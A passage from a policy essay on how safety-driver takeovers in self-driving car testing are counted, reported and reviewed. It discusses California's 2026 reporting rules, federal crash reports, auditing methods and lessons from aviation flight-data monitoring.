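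The engineers had a point about the data, because when a driver waits, reviewers get a real recording of some seconds they would otherwise have to simulate. However, pedestrians and cyclists bear part of the risk without having agreed to it, and a company can get much of the same information in other ways. According to Electrek, Waymo reportedly has a team doing similar work in closed environments with dummies. Drivers could also take over early, and the company could simulate what would have happened otherwise, though the result would be less certain.

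The account is limited because none of the drivers interviewed had been in a crash, and nine people are too few to establish how common the practice was across Tesla's test fleet. Anonymous sources are also hard to check, though the internal documents and similar descriptions from eight drivers make it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the policy. Neither Electrek nor Braga reports a response from Tesla.

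Outsiders report that other companies tell drivers to intervene readily. Templeton wrote in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that safety drivers learn to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable. Braga reports that Cruise and Waymo said they test rigorously in controlled environments or that their systems differ fundamentally from Tesla's. Stated policy is weaker evidence than drivers' accounts of their daily work, because a company can tell drivers to be cautious and still question them about each takeover.

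### Late without meaning to be

Drivers may take over late without meaning to, because they were looking elsewhere, misread the situation or needed time to move a foot to the pedal. Researchers usually study such delays by having the car prompt the driver to take over, then measuring the time from that warning to the first steering or braking input. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions in automated* (Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier experiments) in which this takeover time had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds.

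Takeover times vary considerably with conditions. In the same meta-analysis, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, while a warning by sound or vibration cut 1.41 seconds. People taking over for a second time were one second faster. Another study that Papadimitriou and colleagues cite found that drivers took 0.27 seconds longer for each extra second they had to take over. Some slow takeovers are sensible, because a driver with plenty of time can look around before acting.

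Touching the brake doesn't immediately make the car safe either. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose measuring the time until the driver no longer needs to brake to avoid a collision. In the example at the start, the braking alone takes two seconds. They also cite evidence that faster takeovers can be lower in quality.

Takeovers can be poor even when drivers have nothing to gain from reacting late or badly. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 40 people, who had no takeover count to protect, used a driving simulator on a 7.6-mile loop that resembled a highway. The automation drove at 55 or 65 mph and then disengaged, with a sound and an icon on the central console, and the participants had to steer through an S-shaped curve. In 69% of cases the car unintentionally left its lane. The average maximum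 drift from the lane's centre was 3 feet at the lower speed and 6.5 feet at the higher one.

The drivers' accounts were also unreliable. All but one described their takeover as successful, and half said they had not seen the icon. After taking over, 78% steered and accelerated instead of braking, and 32% of those later remembered having braked. The sample is small and the results are preliminary, but they suggest that reviewers should check a driver's explanation against the pedal data.

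Both sets of results come from cars that warn the driver. When a car makes a mistake without warning, a test driver must first notice that something is wrong. That could make him slower than the drivers in the experiments, although a trained test driver who is watching the road should do better than someone holding a phone.

Gaze data from a single event can help reviewers distinguish hesitation from inattention, but it doesn't always show why the driver hesitated. A driver who watched a cyclist for two seconds with a foot over the brake may have chosen to wait, or may have been unsure what the cyclist would do.

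Pressure to wait should be easier to detect across many takeovers. If a company introduced a bonus for fewer takeovers and its drivers began to react half a second later on average, the delay would be undetectable in any one event, because it is only a third of the standard deviation in the meta-analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an analyst would need about 130 takeovers from before the bonus and 130 from after, in similar situations. A large test fleet could collect that many quickly. Deciding when each hazard became visible would be harder, since there is no warning from which to measure the reaction time.

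### Takeovers that disappear from the count

A company can also improve its figures without asking drivers to wait, by deciding afterwards that some takeovers don't count. Some filtering is reasonable, such as leaving out takeovers at the end of a shift. But Koopman expects pressure to exclude doubtful cases, where a company may attribute a takeover to something harmless when the car should have driven better.

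Consumer Watchdog's article says the definition leaves some latitude, so one company may report an event while another omits a nearly identical one. Templeton guessed in 2022 that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to report only true safety events. In the figures he discussed a year earlier, Waymo, Cruise and AutoX each reported more than 20,000 miles per disengagement, while Aurora reported 330. This gap of more than 60 to 1 could come from better software, easier roads or a narrower definition, and we can't tell these causes apart from the rates alone.

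Companies can obscure as much through a report's wording as through its total. Consumer Watchdog contrasts Delphi's explanations with Waymo's. Delphi reported that its cars couldn't read traffic signals because of "poor sun conditions" and had trouble changing lanes in heavy traffic. Waymo's most common category was "software discrepancy", from which an outsider can't learn what the car did on the road. An expert quoted in the same article wanted to know how bad the avoided outcome had to be before Waymo included a takeover.

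The relabelling that most distorts a safety estimate may barely change the published miles per takeover. Suppose a company records 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles, of which 20 were needed. Reclassifying 60 harmless takeovers as routine raises the published figure from 1,000 miles per takeover to 2,500, but doesn't change the estimate of how the software would perform alone. If the company instead reclassifies ten of the needed ones, the published figure rises only to 1,111, while the recorded number of needed takeovers halves. A reviewer who looks only for large jumps in the published figure would therefore investigate the harmless change and miss the serious one.

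A software change can also reduce the number of disengagements. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars*, describes a Tesla update that keeps trying to recover from errors that would previously have made it hand over immediately. Alex Roy's team used it to drive from Los Angeles to New York without a takeover. The feature activated twice on the way and recovered both times, so it may be a real improvement. But part of the fall in disengagements comes from a change in when the software hands over, and comparisons with older versions have to allow for that. A driver attempting such a record also has an unusually strong reason not to touch the wheel, although Hurd doesn't report that anyone delayed a necessary takeover.

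Relabelling a takeover is safer for people on the road than delaying it, because the driver still brakes in time. But it does more harm to the record, since the log of a late takeover at least shows hard braking and a small gap. If auditors make relabelling difficult but every takeover still counts against the company, the easiest way left to improve the number is to have fewer takeovers, and drivers will feel that pressure. Auditors can check for relabelling by comparing labels with sensor data. For example, an "end of shift" label is suspect if the takeover began with braking at 6 m/s², as is a "courtesy to another driver" label if the car ended up three feet from a cyclist.

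## What regulators require, and how a duty to review could work

An auditor can compare a company's labels with its sensor data only if the company has to keep and share both. For more than ten years, California came closest to requiring this, because companies testing automated driving systems there had to report some takeovers every year. In April 2026 the state replaced that requirement with a different one, but neither required companies to work out what the car would have done without the takeover.

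### California's old rule

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for testing self-driving cars in the state. Under its old rule, section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations (*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*), a disengagement counted if the car detected a failure of its technology, or if the test driver had to take immediate manual control to operate the car safely. In a driverless car, it also counted if somebody had to switch the technology off to keep people inside or nearby safe. The company's annual report had to give the type of road, who ended automated mode, and a plain-language description of the cause for each disengagement, along with each car's monthly miles.

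Takeovers for coffee breaks and shift changes clearly fell outside this definition, but cautious takeovers were harder to classify. For example, a test driver might brake for a pedestrian at the kerb, and the log might show that the software was about to brake too. The rule contained no test for deciding whether safe operation required such a takeover, so each company applied its own.

The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in that period, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Of those miles, 4.192 million were driverless, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. That leaves about 5 million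 miles on which a test driver could have taken over. The DMV adds that it doesn't intend the reports for comparing companies.

Companies didn't have to report disengagements in cars operating under a commercial permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. A state bill, AB 3061, would have extended the reporting duty to commercial cars from July 2025, but it didn't become law. By the end, the reports covered only a small part of the automated driving in the state.

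### What replaced it

California DMV's new rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, took effect on 28 April 2026. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. Such a failure is a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that work "on a sustained basis", including when the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

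Monthly reports replace annual ones from 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The annual series stops at the end of November 2025, so takeovers from the nearly nine months in between will apparently appear in neither series. Anyone comparing the two series will also have to allow for the change of definition.

The new reports are more precise about time and place. They give the date, time and coordinates to four decimal places, which locates a takeover to within about 11 metres. However, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has no field for the software version or for who ended automated mode. Companies enter the causes as numbers from a list of nine, such as 1 for a software issue, 3 for the actions of other road users and 4 for the weather.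 The instructions still ask for a plain-language description that a non-technical person could follow, but a company might enter only "1, 4", which is less informative than Delphi's earlier report of poor sun conditions.

The rule requires companies to report all such failures "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likely outcomes". If a sensor fails and the driver takes over, the company must report the event even if its simulator shows that the car would have stopped safely. This closes a gap that Templeton described in 2021, when he wrote that Waymo disregarded disengagements that were harmless in simulation.

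Beyond the form, the department may require up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before any reported failure, including the car's speed, the software's braking and steering commands, and camera footage marked with the objects the software was tracking. This is most of what a reviewer needs to judge the takeover. But the rule doesn't require the department to request the data or judge any takeover, and this power applies only to events that meet the new definition.

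### The department's reasons

The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped disengagement reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. It wants data that reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". There is a good argument for the change. Counting cautious takeovers puts pressure on drivers to delay them, and the new rule removes some of that pressure.

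The text of section 227.50 doesn't support the department's further claim that the old rule required companies to report any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. The rule covered detected failures and takeovers that safety required. Companies routinely left out other deactivations, as Waymo did with most of its cars' exits from automated mode in 2016. The department's press release of February 2026 describes the duty differently again, as covering takeovers due to "a technology failure or other concern".

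The claim fits much better with a draft that the California DMV proposed and then dropped, printed in its *Express Terms* (2026). The draft would have required companies to report every disengagement that the test driver thought appropriate, except for planned tests and disengagements at the edge of the area where the system could operate. Each report would have included the software version, who ended automated mode, and a primary cause from a detailed list that separated errors of perception, prediction and motion planning. For driverless cars, the draft also covered cases where a remote worker stepped in without a request from the car.

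This draft would have created the best public record of takeovers anywhere, but companies objected to the number of reports it would have required. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, they argued that reporting routine deactivations would be burdensome and would distract the department from events that matter for safety. Waymo had made a related point in its report for 2016, calling disengagements "a natural part of the testing process". The objection about volume is reasonable, but the department could have met it by asking for a monthly total of routine takeovers and details only for the others.

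### When the software works as designed and drives badly

Under the old rule, companies had to judge whether safety required a takeover, but now they have to judge whether something malfunctioned. The test driver usually can't tell at the time, so an engineer has to find the cause before the company knows whether it has to report the takeover. Outsiders still don't see the takeovers a company leaves out of its reports.

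The hardest cases are bad decisions by software that is running as its engineers wrote it. For example, every component was working when the Munich van turned left in front of a car hidden by a bus.

On a narrow reading, this isn't a malfunction. Car engineers distinguish faults in a system from the limits of a system that works as intended, and each has its own international standard (ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for limits). The California rules make the same distinction. They require a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) that covers both "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function". A company's lawyer could argue that the department knew the difference and chose the word "malfunction" deliberately. The words "on a sustained basis" also fit a broken sensor better than one poor decision.

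A broader reading also has support. The definition includes degraded driving, and the form has codes for software issues and for the actions of other road users. The department also wrote that it wanted to capture actual performance issues. Turning into the path of oncoming traffic is surely a performance issue.

| Event | Old rule | Abandoned draft | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the system asks the driver to take over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
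| The software loses track of a bus ahead and accelerates | Yes | Yes | Yes, if losing track is a malfunction |
| The software doesn't allow for a car hidden behind a bus | Yes | Yes | Only on the broad reading |
| The driver brakes for a pedestrian the software had already planned to brake for | Arguable | Yes | No |
| The driver switches to manual at the end of a shift | No | Probably | No |

The totals could depend heavily on how a company reads the rule. For the 30 Munich disengagements, a company that reported only broken hardware and the positioning error would file four reports. One that also reported every perception and planning failure would file 24. Both could believe they were following the rule, but the public would see six times as many reports from the second company, even though the systems were identical.

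The department could settle what counts as a "malfunction" by publishing a page of worked examples, including the hidden car and the red light at an empty junction. Until it does, the counts will depend partly on how each company interprets the word.

### What San Francisco wanted to know

San Francisco's transport agencies had a different complaint about the old reports. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The California Assembly paper summarizes the authority's letter, which described emergency calls about driverless cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. The authority believed the reported incidents were only a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night when few people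 were about. The incidents were concentrated downtown and on streets with public transport or cycle routes.

Disengagement reports were little help with stopped cars, because a stationary car may have no takeover to report and cars in commercial service were exempt. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV knew about these stops only from social media and the news.

The 2026 rules address these cases directly by requiring companies with driverless cars to report "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs somebody to retrieve or drive it. Reports from test fleets include the location, the duration in minutes, and whether the car blocked emergency services or stood on railway tracks. San Francisco's transport agency opened its comments on the revised draft by praising the department's leadership (SFMTA, 2025). The city will learn far more about stranded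 cars than before, but it may learn less about cars that a test driver had to stop from hitting someone.

The new reports of hard braking could help a little. During testing, a company must report when the automated driving system slows the car by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more. But the rule applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher, which excludes most residential streets. It also covers only braking by the system, so the company doesn't have to file a braking report if the test driver brakes first.

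Police officers have become another source of evidence. Since 1 July 2026 they can issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a car in automated mode break a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the department within 72 hours. If a test car runs a red light, for example, the officer's notice is a record that doesn't depend on the company's view of what malfunctioned. However, officers will see very few of these violations, and if the test driver brakes in time, no violation occurs.

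### Federal crash reports and the 30-second window

The US government requires crash reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and driver assistance. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver had taken over before the crash.

A crash in California in October 2021 shows why such a window is needed. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California Assembly paper quotes an account of the federal investigation, which found that tiny rounding errors had made the system shut itself down and that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. If the order covered only crashes in which the system was still on at impact, the company would not have had to report this one.

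The window is also easy to apply, because nobody has to decide what caused the crash. It will include some crashes in which a human had been driving for 20 seconds and made an unrelated mistake, but a reviewer can separate those out later. Under California's definition of a failure, by contrast, the company first makes the difficult judgement of what counts, and the department sees only the cases that do.

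The federal order leaves out takeovers that succeed. A company has to file a report if the driver brakes too late and hits a pedestrian, but not if he brakes in time, however badly the software was driving. The reported figures therefore exclude crashes that drivers prevented. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. Since 2021 they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, most of them minor, and two deaths.

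California now requires companies to send it the same report they send the federal government about crashes in the state, and they would still have to report to California if the federal government withdrew its order. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the state's new duties overlap with federal ones. For crashes, the overlap adds little work because the state accepts the federal content and deadlines.

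### The UK, the EU and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an approved self-driving car drives. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in 2027. An inspector could in principle examine a takeover that prevented a crash, but the Act doesn't require anyone to review every such takeover.

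In the EU, a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authority that approved the vehicle. The new UN Regulation 185 also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report problems. Both cover more than crashes, because an event can matter for safety even if nobody is hit. But the manufacturer normally has to recognize the event as critical first, which raises the same difficulty as the word "malfunction" in California.

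China's 2021 national rules for road tests require a test car to store at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident or failure, three times as much as California can request. These rules preserve evidence, but they don't require a company to judge how the car would have driven without the takeover.

### Owners' takeovers and remote assistance

Owners of cars with driver assistance take over far more times in total than test drivers do, because there are so many more of them, yet regulators collect almost no data on these takeovers. California's testing rules exclude systems that need constant supervision, which covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The federal order covers these cars only when they crash. Tesla's published figures don't provide the missing data.

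California now requires manufacturers to report some takeovers in privately owned cars with more capable systems, which let the driver look away but may ask him to take over. They must report each takeover they learn of that was a response to a system failure. The reports are quarterly and began in September 2026. To protect owners' privacy, manufacturers can leave out the date, time, place and vehicle number. An outsider could count these takeovers, but couldn't match one to a crash report or tell whether ten happened at the same junction. Manufacturers could add the month and the type of road without identifying anyone. The missing details hardly matter for now, since the California Assembly paper lists only one company with a permit for such a car.

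Remote assistance is still mostly hidden from the public. Waymo has disclosed how many agents it has on duty, but that number doesn't show how often they help. Senator Markey's inquiry asked for the number of interventions and was refused.

California's immobilization reports will provide a partial answer. They list what the company tried before a person moved the car, including remote assistance. The reports will mainly show cases in which remote assistance failed, because a stop apparently doesn't count if nobody had to retrieve or drive the car, even if a remote agent took eight minutes to free it with advice. Some of these stops may count after all, since the form includes "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a car can leave the lane.

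The department itself will know more. A company that wants to operate without drivers must explain in its safety case when its cars ask for help, how fast agents respond, what they can see, and the connection's average and longest delays. These requirements don't include a count of interventions, although the company needs one to manage its own staff. Publishing the number of requests per thousand miles, and the share in which the agent corrected the car's proposed action, would reveal very little about how the software works.

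### Who should review

Reviewed takeovers would be most useful to regulators when they decide whether a company can remove its test drivers. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company testing light vehicles must first complete 50,000 miles with a driver. If a car has no contacts over that distance, its true rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), which is eight times the unaided rate that Waymo's 2020 data imply. The distance alone is therefore weak evidence, and even that upper limit applies to the car and its driver together. A test driver may take over hundreds of times in those 50,000 miles, and each takeover provides some information about the software.

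The company is the obvious first reviewer because it has the logs, the exact software version and the simulator, and its engineers need to find the faults anyway. But it also benefits from a favourable verdict. The department faced this problem in October 2023, after another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The California Assembly paper reports claims that when Cruise showed the department a video of the crash, it paused the video before the dragging. Cruise lost its driverless permit. So that a company can't leave out part of the record, an outside reviewer needs the complete file and control of the playback.

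An independent auditor could have both, but would have a conflict of interest if the company chose and paid it. The regulator could instead assign auditors and recover the cost through permit fees, though California's current fees would cover little auditing. The department charges $3,600 to process a driverless testing application for up to ten cars, which would pay for 36 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

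An agency's own staff would be the most independent reviewers, but few agencies employ people who can run a company's driving software. Some checks don't require running it. A reviewer can compare the camera images with the list of detected objects to see that the software missed a pedestrian, then calculate by hand whether the car still had room to stop. It is probably best for the company to review everything and for an outsider to recheck part of its work, using the company's simulator under supervision when the verdict depends on it.

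### Checking the reviewer's work

The outside check works only if someone other than the company controls the list of events. Cars should automatically log every end of automated mode, whatever the reason, and the company should submit the full list before it labels anything. It can then label a takeover as routine but can't remove it from the list. The company should also submit its verdicts before it learns which ones the auditor will recheck, because otherwise it could take special care with those.

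A fairly small random sample can expose widespread mislabelling. Suppose a company has cleared 30,000 takeovers as unneeded and an auditor rechecks 300 of them. If the company was wrong in 5% of cases, the auditor would expect to find 15 mistakes and would almost certainly find at least one. But if the company has hidden only three needed takeovers among the 30,000, the auditor has about a 3% chance of finding any. And even if the sample contains no mistakes, up to 1% of the company's verdicts, or 300 takeovers, could still be wrong. Random checks are a good deterrent, but the auditor also has to look at every takeover with hard braking, a small gap or a missed object.

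The second reviewer shouldn't know the first verdict. Suppose two reviewers each make mistakes in 10% of cases, independently of each other. They will disagree in

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

of cases. A regulator who sees this figure can work backwards to the 10%. Now suppose that the second reviewer sees the first verdict and simply copies it half the time. The two will disagree in only 9% of cases, and the same calculation suggests an error rate of 4.7%. The review looks twice as reliable although neither person has become any better at it.

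Blind review doesn't remove a bias that both people share, such as reliance on the same flawed simulator, so at least one of them should judge some events from the raw recordings before seeing the simulation.

### What to publish

Companies could publish the totals and keep the recordings confidential. A useful report would give the miles driven, the number of times automated mode ended, and the number of takeovers that reviewers found needed, unneeded or unclear. It would give the reviewers' counts separately for contact, near misses and traffic violations, so that a company couldn't improve its figures by choosing the easiest standard. It would also split the figures by software version and road type, and state how often the second reviewer disagreed.

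The table of needed takeovers should also include actual crashes. Otherwise, as in the earlier model of incentives, letting the car crash can look better than preventing the crash.

Short descriptions such as "The software did not allow for a car hidden behind a bus" would also help. That sentence reveals no code and identifies nobody, and other companies could check their own software for the same weakness. Journalists would still rank the companies, as they did before despite the department's statement that its reports weren't meant for comparison. The figures therefore need to be ones that a company can improve only by making its cars drive better.

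### What aviation does

Airlines have reviewed uneventful flights for decades. In flight-data monitoring, a recorder stores the aircraft's speed, height, controls and many other values throughout each flight. Software scans all the flights for values outside set limits, such as too steep a descent near the runway. An analyst checks whether each alert is real, and the airline looks for patterns, such as an airport where many crews approach too fast. International standards call for these programmes for airliners above 27 tonnes, but in the US they are voluntary.

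The scan doesn't depend on the pilot doing anything unusual, which would be valuable in cars too. If a test driver lets the car run a red light, a review that begins with takeovers will miss it. Scanning every drive for red lights crossed, small gaps and late braking could catch it, provided the scan doesn't rely only on the perception software that made the mistake.

The recorded flight data often doesn't show why a pilot acted. Many airlines therefore appoint a gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, who is one of the few people able to link a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper asks the crew what happened and passes on the explanation without their names. US rules bar the Federal Aviation Administration from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

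Pilots can also report their own mistakes. In the US they send these reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and removes names before releasing anything. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident.

Test drivers could have similar protection. A company could use a reviewed takeover to train a driver or fix the software, but not to dismiss the driver or cut his pay, unless he was drunk, asleep or deliberately reckless. Drivers would have less reason to invent a better explanation in their voice notes. An outside reporting line would also let them report a supervisor who told them to wait before taking over, whereas the Project Rodeo drivers went to a journalist.

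The protection shouldn't extend to the manufacturer in the same way. An airline usually monitors its own pilots in aircraft that another company built. A robotaxi developer employs the driver and also writes the software, and the software failed in most needed takeovers. If a regulator promised never to act on reviewed takeovers, it could learn that a fleet regularly fails to detect pedestrians and have no power to take the fleet off the road. The rule could protect the individual driver while still letting the department use the powers it gained in April 2026, such as restricting a fleet's size, hours or area.

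### Cost, trade secrets and liability

The cost of review depends mainly on how often drivers take over. This estimate assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each takeover and that a test car averages 20 mph. At the rate in Waymo's 2020 study, about one disengagement every 205 miles, a driver takes over about once every ten hours, and review adds less than 2% to the driver's paid hours. At the Munich rate of one every 4.9 miles, a driver takes over about every 15 minutes, and review takes two thirds as long as the driving.

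A full review is therefore manageable for a mature fleet but a serious burden for a young company. A fair rule would let companies with frequent takeovers review a random sample by hand, weighted as described earlier, and require a full review before they remove the driver. Takeovers should be rare by then, and a company that still has too many to review probably isn't ready to remove the driver.

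Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publication than to review. California can already demand camera footage and the software's steering and braking commands, but documents in a public agency's files may become public. In 2022 Waymo sued the DMV to stop it from releasing parts of its permit application after a public records request. Auditors could reduce this risk by examining the recordings on the company's premises and taking away only their verdicts and short descriptions. The regulator would need a right to see any recording whose verdict it doubted.

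Liability is harder to deal with. When a reviewer judges that a takeover was needed, the company has a written finding that the car would have hit something or broken the law. If a later version of the software kills someone in a similar situation, the family's lawyer will want that finding, because it suggests the company knew about the fault. The company's lawyers may therefore advise it to review as little as possible, or to describe each event vaguely.

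US law has dealt with a similar problem in accident investigation. Courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the cause of an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the parties can use the underlying facts. A law on takeovers could likewise keep the reviewer's verdict out of court and leave the sensor data available. The family could then hire its own expert to examine the earlier takeovers, and the company couldn't hide a fault by reviewing it. This compromise favours the company somewhat, because many families can't afford an expert, but it may be acceptable if it gets more takeovers reviewed honestly.

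California could begin to introduce a duty to review takeovers without a new law. A company's safety case there must already describe how it investigates incidents and finds their causes. The Department of Motor Vehicles could ask each applicant to include the number of takeovers it reviewed, the standards it used and how often its reviewers disagreed. It could start with companies that want permission to remove the driver.
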